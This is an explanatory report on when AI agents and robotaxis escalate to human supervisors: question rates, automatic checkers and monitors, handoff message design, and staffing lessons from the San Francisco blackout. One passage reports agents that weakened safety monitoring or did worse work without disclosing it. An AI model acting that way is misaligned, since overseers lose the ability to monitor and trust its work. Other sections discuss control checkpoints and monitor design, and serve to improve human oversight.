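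The fall in solved tasks somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap. A model that noticed 80 percent of gaps would find all four in a typical task only about 41 percent of the time. The share of gaps found is a better measure, though it is low too. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues found that training can help. A smaller model trained to ask better questions also improved on a kind of task it hadn't practised.

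Asking all the questions at the start would not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps when it could look at the database before asking, but only 11 percent when it had to ask first. Developers should therefore still expect questions after they approve a plan.

Agents also seem more careful when they discuss an action than when they carry it out. Pochampally first showed models a proposed action and asked whether to proceed, then gave them the same situations as tasks to complete with tools. All ten models checked with the user less often in the second test. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite checked in 47.5 percent of cases in the first test and 4.2 percent in the second. The tests differed in several ways, such as whether the instructions mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop isn't clear. But asking a model what it would do is evidently a poor way to predict whether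 it will call a person.

### Stops and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic has also studied how often Claude Code stops to ask questions and how often users interrupt it, in about 500,000 interactive sessions up to early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on those tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent. A turn is the stretch of work between one stop and the next.

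These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
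| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Part of this behaviour comes from training. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes putting Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of making an assumption. The higher rate of questions on hard tasks suggests that the training has some effect. But Anthropic acknowledges that the figures don't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments. Another limitation is that a language model sorted the reasons for stopping into categories.

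The interruptions may be more informative than the stops. In nearly a third of the interruptions, the user supplied missing context or a correction. Some of these were probably missed escalations, where the agent lacked something it needed, carried on without asking, and was interrupted only because someone happened to be watching. A supervisor of many agents usually isn't watching any particular one, so the same mistake would continue until the agent finished or an alarm went off.

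Experienced users relied more on this kind of watching. They let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in, although experienced users may also give Claude Code harder tasks. This kind of monitoring works better with one agent on screen than with ten in the background.

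### Letting a checker or a stronger model go first

An automatic checker can deal with most requests before a person sees them. Claude Code's automatic mode, which Anthropic describes in its engineering post, sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
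3. Everything else goes to a checker, a separate language model that allows or blocks the action. This includes most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. It stops and calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user can respond, the session ends instead.

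This keeps interruptions rare, but the supervisor mostly hears about agents that are blocked repeatedly. If an agent tries once to delete a live database, gets blocked and moves on, nobody is told. That attempt is worth reporting because it suggests that the agent has misunderstood its task. The supervisor could have the system include such attempts in a daily summary, or call her immediately when an agent attempts any action on a short list.

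The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. But Anthropic found that in most cases where the checker allowed a dangerous action, it had recognised the danger and wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code changes as permission to overwrite their history. Clear written permissions would probably help the checker as much as they help the agent.

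At a larger scale, people see only a tiny part of what automatic monitors find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the rest, so the safety of the arrangement depends almost entirely on how records are selected for staff to read.

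A stronger model can also take over the work itself. In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a small, cheap model operates a computer, and the system hands the task to Claude Opus 5 when the small model seems likely to fail. To judge this, the system compares the small model's internal activity with activity recorded during its past successes and failures. If the current activity looks more like the failures, the system escalates, either at the start of the task or after a particular step. After the handoff, the small model still works out what it would do next every three steps. If its activity again resembles past failures, the system discards Opus 5's next action and tells Opus 5 to reconsider.

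With one small model, the success rate on a set of everyday computer tasks rose from 37 to 74 percent. Using Opus 5 for everything achieved 73 percent and cost about a quarter more. Handing over the same share of tasks at random achieved 62 percent, so the warning signal did improve the results. Continued watching also seems to help, since the success rate was 68 percent without it.

LEASH also roughly tests lack of progress as a trigger for handoffs. With another small model, 58 percent of tasks succeeded when a monitor trained to detect stalls and milestones triggered the handoffs, compared with 60 percent when a slightly smaller share of tasks was handed over at random. This is a single comparison by the developers of a competing method, but it is a reason not to rely on stalls alone.

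The best result required handing over 64 percent of the tasks, which is practical when another model receives them but far too many for a person. Still, a stronger model can't replace the person in every case. It may fix a failing program, but it has no information about which date format the customer uses and no authority to approve deleting the customer's data. It makes sense to try a stronger model first when the agent lacks the skill for a task, and to send questions of preference or permission to the person.

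### When the agent does not know, or does not say

The weakness of self-escalation is that an agent can report only the problems it notices. An agent might be told to ask whenever it is less than 95 percent sure. If it is 99 percent sure in a kind of case where it is right only 90 percent of the time, it will never ask about those cases and will get one in ten wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for passing a task to a stronger model and finds in simulations that the method breaks down when the agent's confidence is inaccurate in this way. Better thresholds don't help, because the error is in the agent's confidence.

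An agent may also have the relevant information but not pass it on. In October and November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened safety monitoring or done worse work without saying so. A policy that relies on agents to report themselves is weakest in these cases.

The usual reply is that some triggers must be independent of the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an extreme version, in which a checkpoint outside the agent decides what to escalate, and the agent cannot suppress or bypass an escalation. After a person approves an action, the checkpoint carries out only that exact action. If too many escalations arrive, it narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. The proposal leaves open how well the person judges each request.

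This reply is convincing for dangerous actions. The developer's database can block the deletion of a table without her approval, whatever the agent believes or says, and a spending limit works even if the agent never notices that it is stuck in a loop. But an outside check can't detect that the agent has guessed a date format, because writing the wrong date looks like ordinary work. The agent's own questions are still the best way to catch such guesses, so the developer should make them easy to ask even if she doesn't trust them for safety.

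Independent triggers also have to catch problems that the agent misses. If an agent reports 60 percent of the problems that need a person, and an outside check catches 70 percent of the rest, 88 percent reach someone. If the check is a similar model that misreads the same instructions, it may catch hardly any of the rest. Limits on spending, access and deletion are cruder than a second model, but they are less likely to share the agent's mistakes because they don't depend on understanding the task. They work only if the agent can't change them, so their settings and passwords have to be stored where it has no access.

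## What a handoff should tell the person

When an escalation reaches the developer, the agent may have worked for hours on a task she has stopped thinking about. The escalation message is often all she reads before she answers. If it leaves out a fact she needs, she can read it carefully and still make the wrong decision.

### Two messages about one folder

Suppose that on Monday she asks an agent to free up space on a shared server. The agent finds a large folder that nobody seems to own, and its next step is to delete it. A poor message might look like this:

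> The folder exports_old (410 GB) appears to be unused. Deleting it will free enough space to finish the cleanup. Proceed? Yes / No

A good message about the same folder is longer:

Suppose a person tells an agent on Monday at 9:02, "Free up 500 GB on the shared server. Don't touch anything still in use." The agent deletes 130 GB of temporary files, which programs can recreate, then pauses to ask about a folder. Its handoff should first ask whether to delete exports_old, a 410 GB folder with no known owner and no backup. It should then quote the instruction, report what the agent has deleted so far, and say that the agent has paused and the folder is unchanged. It should explain that the agent is asking because deletion is permanent and the account that created the folder closed in March. As evidence, it should link to the access log and report that the last file was written 14 months ago,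 but that the billing server read a file 6 days ago. It should also describe the effects of each option: keeping the folder, which means the server fills up in about nine days; moving it to the archive for $10 a month, which is reversible but may break billing until someone updates the file path; or deleting it, which may break billing permanently. Finally, it should say that nine days are left, and that if nobody answers, the folder stays and the question goes to the storage team on Friday.

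The poor message has some basis, since nobody has written to the folder for 14 months. The agent took that to mean that nobody uses it, but the billing server read from it six days ago. The developer couldn't learn this from the poor message, however carefully she read it, just as Hossain's volunteers couldn't tell from the name report.csv that the file contained invoice rows. The good message is about 150 words long, which most adults can read in about 40 seconds.

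Each part is there for a reason.

| Part of the message | Why the supervisor needs it |
|---|---|
| Original goal | She may have forgotten it, or the agent may have drifted away from it |
| What the agent has done | Some of it may need undoing, whatever she decides |
| Current state | Harm may be growing while she reads |
| What triggered the call | She knows what kind of problem to look for |
| Evidence | She can check the agent's conclusion |
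| Options and consequences | The best choice may be neither yes nor no |
| Time left | She can decide whether to investigate first |
| Result of no answer | She knows whether it is safe to wait |

A handoff should give the person's original goal in her own words, because the agent's version may already have changed it. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects, and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. One developer on Reddit described agents that start building on their own earlier assumptions over long sessions. In the folder case, an agent that carried forward only "free up 500 GB" would lose the half of the instruction that protects the billing data. One of the 19 developers described review as looking for "the gap between my intent and the result", which nobody can see in a message that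 contains only the result.

### Catching up after an interruption

An escalation interrupts the developer's current work and sends her back to something she left earlier. Researchers in *interruption recovery* study how well people resume a task after such a break. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) lists increased errors and poorer team coordination among the well-documented effects of interruptions.

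*Assisting interruption recovery in supervisory control of multiple UAVS* reports that early software aids for supervisors had limited success, and describes two new ones for people supervising several drones. One replayed the recent past as a speeded-up animation. The other showed a timeline of events, and clicking on an event displayed the map as it had looked at that moment. Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, report that replay helped people recover from interruptions, particularly when they had missed complex changes, and that the clickable timeline was especially useful. This is probably because the timeline let people go straight to the event that mattered, while the animation also replayed stretches when little happened.

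In a later simulation with a mission commander and a team of drone operators, people with recovery aids caught up faster and more accurately, according to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*.

For the stuck data transfer, a useful history might have three lines:

- 9:14: customer table moved
- 9:31: orders table copied, then connection lost
- Since 9:31: 212 new orders written to the old copy

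The third line is the most important, but the agent's log might not contain it, because the agent didn't write those orders. A good history therefore has to include changes by other people and systems, as well as the agent's actions.

A complete log would take too long to read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for a single task, which would take an average adult about 13 minutes to read. Five such logs would take more than an hour. Many developers write their own histories for this reason. Of the 14 developers interviewed for the paper about running several agents at once, seven kept text files of decisions and results. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues has a routine that saves the current work and the next steps to a file before a break.

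### Do standard handoffs reduce errors?

The best evidence that a handoff's contents affect outcomes comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over their patients at the end of a shift. I-PASS, a standard format for these handoffs, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

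Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) introduced I-PASS in children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, and reported the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. They counted errors for six months before and six months after, at the same time of year, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a patient fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs became more complete but took about as long, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

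The study can't prove that I-PASS caused the drop, because all nine hospitals adopted it and there was no separate comparison group. But the rate of harm from treatment that involved no error hardly changed. If patients had been healthier in the second period, that rate would probably have fallen too.

It is less clear which part of the programme worked, because the doctors also got a two-hour workshop, role-play practice, and feedback from senior colleagues who watched their handoffs. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six, so a complete message doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

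Later results are mixed. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) covers a follow-up in 32 hospitals, where doctors reported 47 percent fewer major harmful events related to handoffs. That figure relies on what doctors remembered at the end of a rotation, and only 59 percent of the surveys came back. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 handoffs and found that handoffs were still more complete after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications hadn't changed significantly. Readmissions have many causes besides poor handoffs, so this is only weak evidence against the format.

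Software could borrow the repeating-back step as well as the list of contents. When the developer answers a request, the agent is the receiver, so it should restate her answer as concrete effects before acting. If she replies "archive it", the agent could respond that it will move 410 GB tonight and that the billing server will lose access until someone changes the file path. She can then notice if she had forgotten about billing.

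### More finished work, but no better at redirecting

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, a tool much closer to the developer's situation. It runs alongside ordinary coding agents, plans which tasks can run at the same time, and records each agent's work at three levels of detail: a one-line summary, a longer account of changes and decisions, and the raw log. A dashboard shows a card for each task, and the card blinks when the agent asks a question, hits an error or stays inactive for too long.

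Sixteen developers each spent up to 20 minutes on one project with ParallelPilot and up to 20 minutes on another without it. Each project had six small tasks, and the order varied between developers.

| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
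| Noticing when agents finished or needed help* | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents* | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control* | 3.94 | 4.31 |

*The developers' own ratings from 1 to 7. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

The study's headline 63 percent gain is in tasks finished per minute. The number of tasks finished rose by 36 percent, and might have risen further if there had been more than six to do. The developers also supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment.

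The developers became much better at noticing that an agent needed them but hardly any better at redirecting it, though with only 16 people the study could have missed a modest gain in control. This difference makes sense, because a blinking card shows that an agent is stuck, but the developer still has to work out what it should do differently. The study didn't require developers to review code, so it can't show whether they would have caught more faults. When Long and colleagues asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

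Some of the effort that ParallelPilot saved had apparently been useful. Without ParallelPilot, developers had to work out what an agent had been doing each time they returned to it, and two said this refreshed their memory. One described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation". Another was "less likely to ask follow-up questions in the terminal and deeply inspect".

### When summaries steer and details overload

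An agent that writes a summary also chooses what to leave out. In the poor message about the folder, "appears to be unused" is the agent's conclusion, but it looks like a fact. A supervisor who accepts it only has to decide whether to delete an unused folder, and will obviously approve the deletion.

Detailed explanations may make it harder for people to understand what agents are doing. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) had 78 online workers each watch one of five 90-second recordings of four drones on a search mission. In two of the recordings, one drone correctly reported a person while another wrongly reported mist. When the display showed only each event and the drone's response, 64 percent of viewers understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48 percent when it gave detailed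 explanations. Each recording had about 16 online viewers on average, so the difference is two or three people.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations worsen automation bias. Viewers got 62.5 percent of the facts about the mission right when a single drone correctly reported mist, but only 23 percent when a single drone mistook an object for a person. Five of the seven experienced viewers accepted that mistake. This is good evidence that people tend to believe a drone that is wrong, but not that the explanations were the cause, because every version of the display contained some explanation.

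Viewers could correctly report four details about the drones and their surroundings on average, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. The good message about the folder has nine parts. That is less of a problem when the message stays on the screen than when people have to remember a short video. But a supervisor with several requests waiting may read only the top, so a notification should contain the decision, what she could lose, the time left and what happens if she doesn't answer. The other parts can appear when she opens it.

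### Evidence, first opinions and grouping

One remedy is to show raw evidence beside the summary. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang put the relevant video frames in the same box as the explanation, so people could check a drone's report without searching the screen. Long and colleagues similarly recommend a short path from an agent's status back to the code.

The handoff message itself should include the most telling facts, especially any that could prove the agent wrong, because a link to the evidence isn't enough when the supervisor is busy. With one event on the screen, more than 80 percent of the online workers looked at the drone's video or mentioned wanting to, but with two events, only about 20 percent reported looking at both videos. In the folder case, the fact that could prove the agent wrong is the date a file was last read.

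The agent also shouldn't choose these facts. For example, the storage system can include in every deletion request the data's size, when it was last written and read, and whether a backup exists. The agent then can't leave out an awkward fact, either by mistake or deliberately. This works well for common actions with known risks, but nobody can prepare a standard list for every unusual case.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tried to save attention another way, by showing the detailed explanation only when a drone was unsure. But confident mistakes then come with the least evidence. In one of their recordings, the display left out the details because a drone was highly confident about mist that didn't exist.

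A second remedy is to ask for the supervisor's view before showing her the recommendation. The developer would see her instruction and the evidence, then answer "Is anyone still using this folder?" before the system reveals that the agent wants to delete it. A recommendation she hasn't seen can't steer her, and a disagreement would give her a reason to look again. Neither the drone study nor the ParallelPilot study tested this, so its benefit for supervisors of several agents is uncertain. Asking first also takes longer, and a tired supervisor may type any answer to get to the next screen. It seems worth trying for a few irreversible decisions a week, but not for routine questions such as which date format to use.

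Grouping related requests also saves time. If three agents ask separately about files from the same closed account, the developer has to find out three times who took over the account owner's work. With a single message listing all the files that depend on the answer, she would only have to find out once, and she would give all three agents the same answer.

A wrong answer to a grouped request affects everything in the group. Grouping can also hide an exception. If eleven folders contain temporary files and the twelfth is exports_old, the message "Delete 12 folders?" makes the twelfth look as harmless as the rest. It is safer to group requests only when the same fact settles all of them and a mistake on any of them would have similar consequences. The developer could approve the eleven temporary folders together and get a separate message about exports_old.

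## Staffing for many requests at once: lessons from robotaxis

A developer with five agents can usually answer their messages before many more arrive. A company with thousands of driverless taxis needs a team to answer requests, and has to decide how many people to have on duty. This is hard to decide because hundreds of cars may need help at the same moment, for the same reason.

### Advice from a distance

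In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their driverless vehicles from a desk. The replies mostly describe the same arrangement, called *remote assistance*. The vehicle drives itself, and when it encounters something unclear, it sends a request to a person, who answers a question or suggests a path. The software then checks whether the vehicle can safely follow the advice, and can reject it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher advising human truck drivers.

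According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company had about 70 people on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, but nobody watches a particular group. Each request goes to a free person with the right certification, who then returns to the pool. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions and other emergencies.

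Waymo's staff don't steer the cars, except that a specially trained member of the senior team can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a fast lane. Waymo says nobody has done this outside training. Tesla's operators can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

Waymo also told Markey in its letter that advice reaches the car within seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions itself before anyone answers. The ratio of 43 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars need an answer and how long each answer takes. As with the fan-out formula, a fleet that asks half as often needs roughly half as much attention.

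### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars also sometimes asked a person to confirm that they should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests piled up. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

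SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of what happened next:

- **2:20 p.m.** The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it to make room for other units.
- **About 3:00 p.m.** Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. By about 8:00 they have made 31 calls, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, and have spent most of that time on hold.
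- **5:14 p.m.** An ambulance sets out, but a disabled Waymo car blocks its way. It arrives 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 p.m.** Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units. At 5:53, a dispatcher is still on hold with the company.
- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspends its service.
- **6:00 to 8:00 p.m.** The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day.

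Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, and in 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car. (It also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops.)

These figures don't show exactly how much harm the cars did. Waymo pointed out in a filing with the state regulator that a stopped car may not have needed any help. The city believes it missed many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency, and it finds it hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The delayed ambulance and the blocked fire crews are much firmer evidence of harm.

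Experts initially disagreed about the cause. Some quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also considered whether the cars had rejected the staff's advice, or whether Waymo sorted and assigned requests poorly when there were too many. Waymo's own account points to too many requests. In Fortune (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman called it an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. His view is mostly convincing, although software also determined how often the cars requested help, and Waymo's main remedy was to change that software.

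Waymo now gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. But at a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives wouldn't say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

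### How a queue forms

To plan staffing, a company needs to know the *offered load*, which is the number of people that the incoming requests would keep busy all the time:

offered load = requests per minute × minutes per request

Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, or 50 a minute in total, and each request takes a person one minute. The requests would keep an average of 50 people busy, so a staff of 70 could handle them with 20 to spare. One minute is probably pessimistic for Waymo, whose staff usually need only seconds.

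Having more people than the offered load doesn't mean that nobody waits, because requests arrive unevenly. The *Erlang C formula*, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, gives the chance that a request finds everyone busy. With *N* people and an offered load of *A*, where *A* is smaller than *N*:

chance of waiting = X / (S + X)

X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

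S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1) / (N−1)!

S covers all the situations in which at least one person is free, and X covers those in which everyone is busy. The requests that have to wait do so for an average of (minutes per request) / (N − A). For 70 people and one-minute requests, the formula gives these results:

| Requests per minute | Share that have to wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|
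| 50 | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 60 | 15% | 6 seconds |
| 65 | 44% | 12 seconds |
| 69 | 86% | 1 minute |

Waiting gets much worse just before everyone is fully busy. An increase from 65 to 69 requests a minute raises the load by only 6 percent but makes the average wait five times as long.

The table also shows why companies pool their staff. At 50 requests a minute, each of the 70 people is busy about 71 percent of the time, and almost no request waits. If one person worked alone and was equally busy, 71 percent of requests would wait, for three and a half minutes on average. A developer who supervises her agents alone therefore needs more spare time than a member of a large team.

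Now suppose 150 requests arrive each minute. The formula no longer applies, because requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. The 70 people answer 70 requests a minute, so the queue grows by up to 80 cars every minute and could reach 400 after five minutes.

This is an upper bound, because a stopped car sends no new requests. If the 150 requests come from 829 cars, each moving car sends one about every five and a half minutes. As more cars stop, fewer requests arrive, and the queue levels off when about 390 cars are moving, since those send 70 requests a minute. Of the other 440 or so, which are stopped, 70 are getting help and about 370 are waiting, for more than five minutes each.

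The blackout was less extreme than this example. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened in the four hours before Waymo suspended its service, there would have been fewer than seven a minute. The length of each request also matters as much as the number of requests. If each answer took 20 seconds, 150 requests a minute would be an offered load of only 50, which 70 people could handle easily. But a dark, jammed junction probably takes longer to understand than an ordinary one, so an emergency may increase both the number of requests and the time each one takes.

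### Why staffing for the average fails

Waymo plans its staffing from past request volumes by city and time of day, along with forecasts of trips and mileage. This should work well for a busy Saturday night. Random variation isn't much of a problem either. If requests arrive independently at an average of 50 per minute, only about four minutes a day will have more than 70, and a minute with 150 will practically never happen.

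During a blackout, hundreds of cars meet the same problem and send the same request, so a level of demand that should never occur if requests were independent can last for hours. No amount of data from ordinary days will reveal this risk. Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiments on waiting times, told Axios that a power cut is "not an edge case", since California has them all the time.

AI agents may be more prone to this than cars. If a company runs 500 copies of the same model, an update that makes the model slightly more cautious could double the number of questions overnight. Adding agents doesn't spread the risk if they share the same model, login service and instructions.

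Good performance in ordinary conditions can hide the problem of many requests at once, as a fleet of delivery robots in Seoul shows. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. Woowa Brothers, which runs the service, credits a system that gives people a task only when a robot needs help, so they no longer have to watch every robot continuously. Interventions per delivery also fell to about an eighth of the original level. That alone could explain the change, since eight times two or three is 16 to 24 robots.

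The figures come from a company announcement, which gives no response times or error rates. The 99.2 percent is a share of distance, despite the headline, so it doesn't show how often a person stepped in. The fleet has just over 20 robots, so one person may be covering all of it. If snow stopped every robot at once and each needed five minutes of that person's time, the last would wait more than an hour and a half.

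### Preparing for a surge

The easiest remedy is to keep cars from sending the same request hundreds of times. One person can confirm that the power is out in a district, and the system can pass this on to every car there. If 120 of the 150 requests a minute are about dark signals, a single answer reduces the load to 30 a minute. Waymo's outage updates are based on this idea. The answer has to allow for exceptions, though, because police were directing traffic at some San Francisco junctions, and a car shouldn't treat those as four-way stops.

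Prioritizing the remaining requests can keep a car that is blocking an ambulance from waiting behind one on an empty street, though it doesn't reduce the total amount of waiting. The system needs data on what each stopped car is blocking, and it may have to free cars in a particular order. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a car at the back of a jam would have been useless until the car in front moved. Calls from emergency services need their own staff, because the event that overloads the request queue also overloads the hotline.

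Keeping enough people on duty for the worst case would be expensive. A company that kept 160 people ready for 150 one-minute requests a minute would have about 110 of them idle in normal conditions. Reserve staff who can join at short notice cost less. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it can activate extra staff or transfer requests to another centre if a centre gets too busy, and Waymo can also move work between its four centres. Moving work helps most when the emergency is local and the other cities are quiet. But a queue can build within minutes, so reserves who need half an hour to log in will arrive too late to prevent it.

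Zoox also makes fewer robotaxis available when its staff are overloaded. This limits the load directly, and a company can work out the limit in advance:

largest fleet = people on duty / (requests per car per minute × minutes per request)

The staffing calculation should use the request rate in an emergency. In the assumed blackout, each car requests help every five and a half minutes, so 70 people could support about 385 cars, though they could easily support 3,000 on a normal day. The company also has to act early. Waymo suspended its service more than three and a half hours after the first fire crew found a car in its way. The city's reports peaked after the suspension, because cars that no longer take passengers still have to get off the street.

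### A fallback that doesn't block others

All of these remedies can fail, so each agent needs a safe fallback for when it gets no answer. In their letters to Markey, the companies mostly describe what happens when the connection breaks or nobody responds. An Aurora truck would pull off the freeway, and a Motional robotaxi would come to a controlled stop.

Engineers call the result a *minimal risk condition*, but Smith argues that the standard definition is too loose. For years he has pushed for a minimum requirement, so that a company can't count stopping in a live traffic lane as safe when a human driver wouldn't stop there. He suggests that a car that stops this way while waiting for advice arguably shouldn't qualify as "level 4", the industry's term for a car that needs no human to take over within its operating area.

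The blackout adds another reason for a stricter definition. A company has to judge a fallback by what happens when the whole fleet uses it at once. One car that stops at a junction with its hazard lights on is a nuisance, though stopping may be safer than driving on when unsure. If hundreds of cars do the same, they can close the roads that ambulances need, and they also block each other in.

A better fallback for a car at a dark signal would be to wait a fixed time for confirmation and then follow the four-way-stop rule, or pull over if the junction looks too confusing. Waymo's cars could already apply that rule. The fallback has to cover late answers as well as lost connections, because a car with a perfect connection can still be 300th in the queue.

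Software agents can block each other too. A coding agent that pauses halfway through a database change may hold a lock that stops every other agent from using the same table. Its fallback should be to undo the change or finish a safe part of it, release the lock, and then wait.

### A wrong answer that the car followed

Fast answers from remote staff are useful only if they are right. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside met a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car correctly stopped and sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Novi, Michigan,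 answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

The escalation policy worked in this case, and a person answered in time. But the answer led to a worse outcome than no answer would have, because without it the car would have stayed where it was for longer. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the person got it wrong. This is only a guess, but the scene might have looked normal because five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

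All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the car can detect the danger itself, as in Motional's example of an object in the suggested path. It is much less plausible when the car asks a question its own software can't settle. The Waymo car didn't know whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

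The car should therefore treat the two answers differently, because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" only means a short wait behind a bus. It would make sense to require a second person to agree before the car acts on a "No", at least while its own cameras show something that looks like a stop arm. This would double the staff time for such requests, but they should be a small share of the total.

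Waymo had already issued a recall in December 2025 to update the software in 3,067 cars because of similar incidents. According to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began reviewing in November 2026 whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. It isn't clear how many of the incidents involved advice from a person, so the Austin case doesn't show that remote assistance is the main cause.

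### What the companies disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarizes the companies' replies. Its most important finding is that all seven refused to disclose how often people intervene. Without that number, nobody outside a company can calculate the offered load or judge whether its staff could handle a day with unusually many requests.

Waymo replied that the raw number of requests isn't a useful measure because its cars resolve most of them without human help. That is a fair objection to publishing only the raw number, but the company could also publish how many requests people answer, how long each takes, and how long the wait is for the slowest 1 percent. Waymo told Markey that these details would help competitors. That may be true, but the city has to plan its emergency services around these cars.

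Markey's office also criticises *network delay*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the person. The average one-way delay ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for its staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

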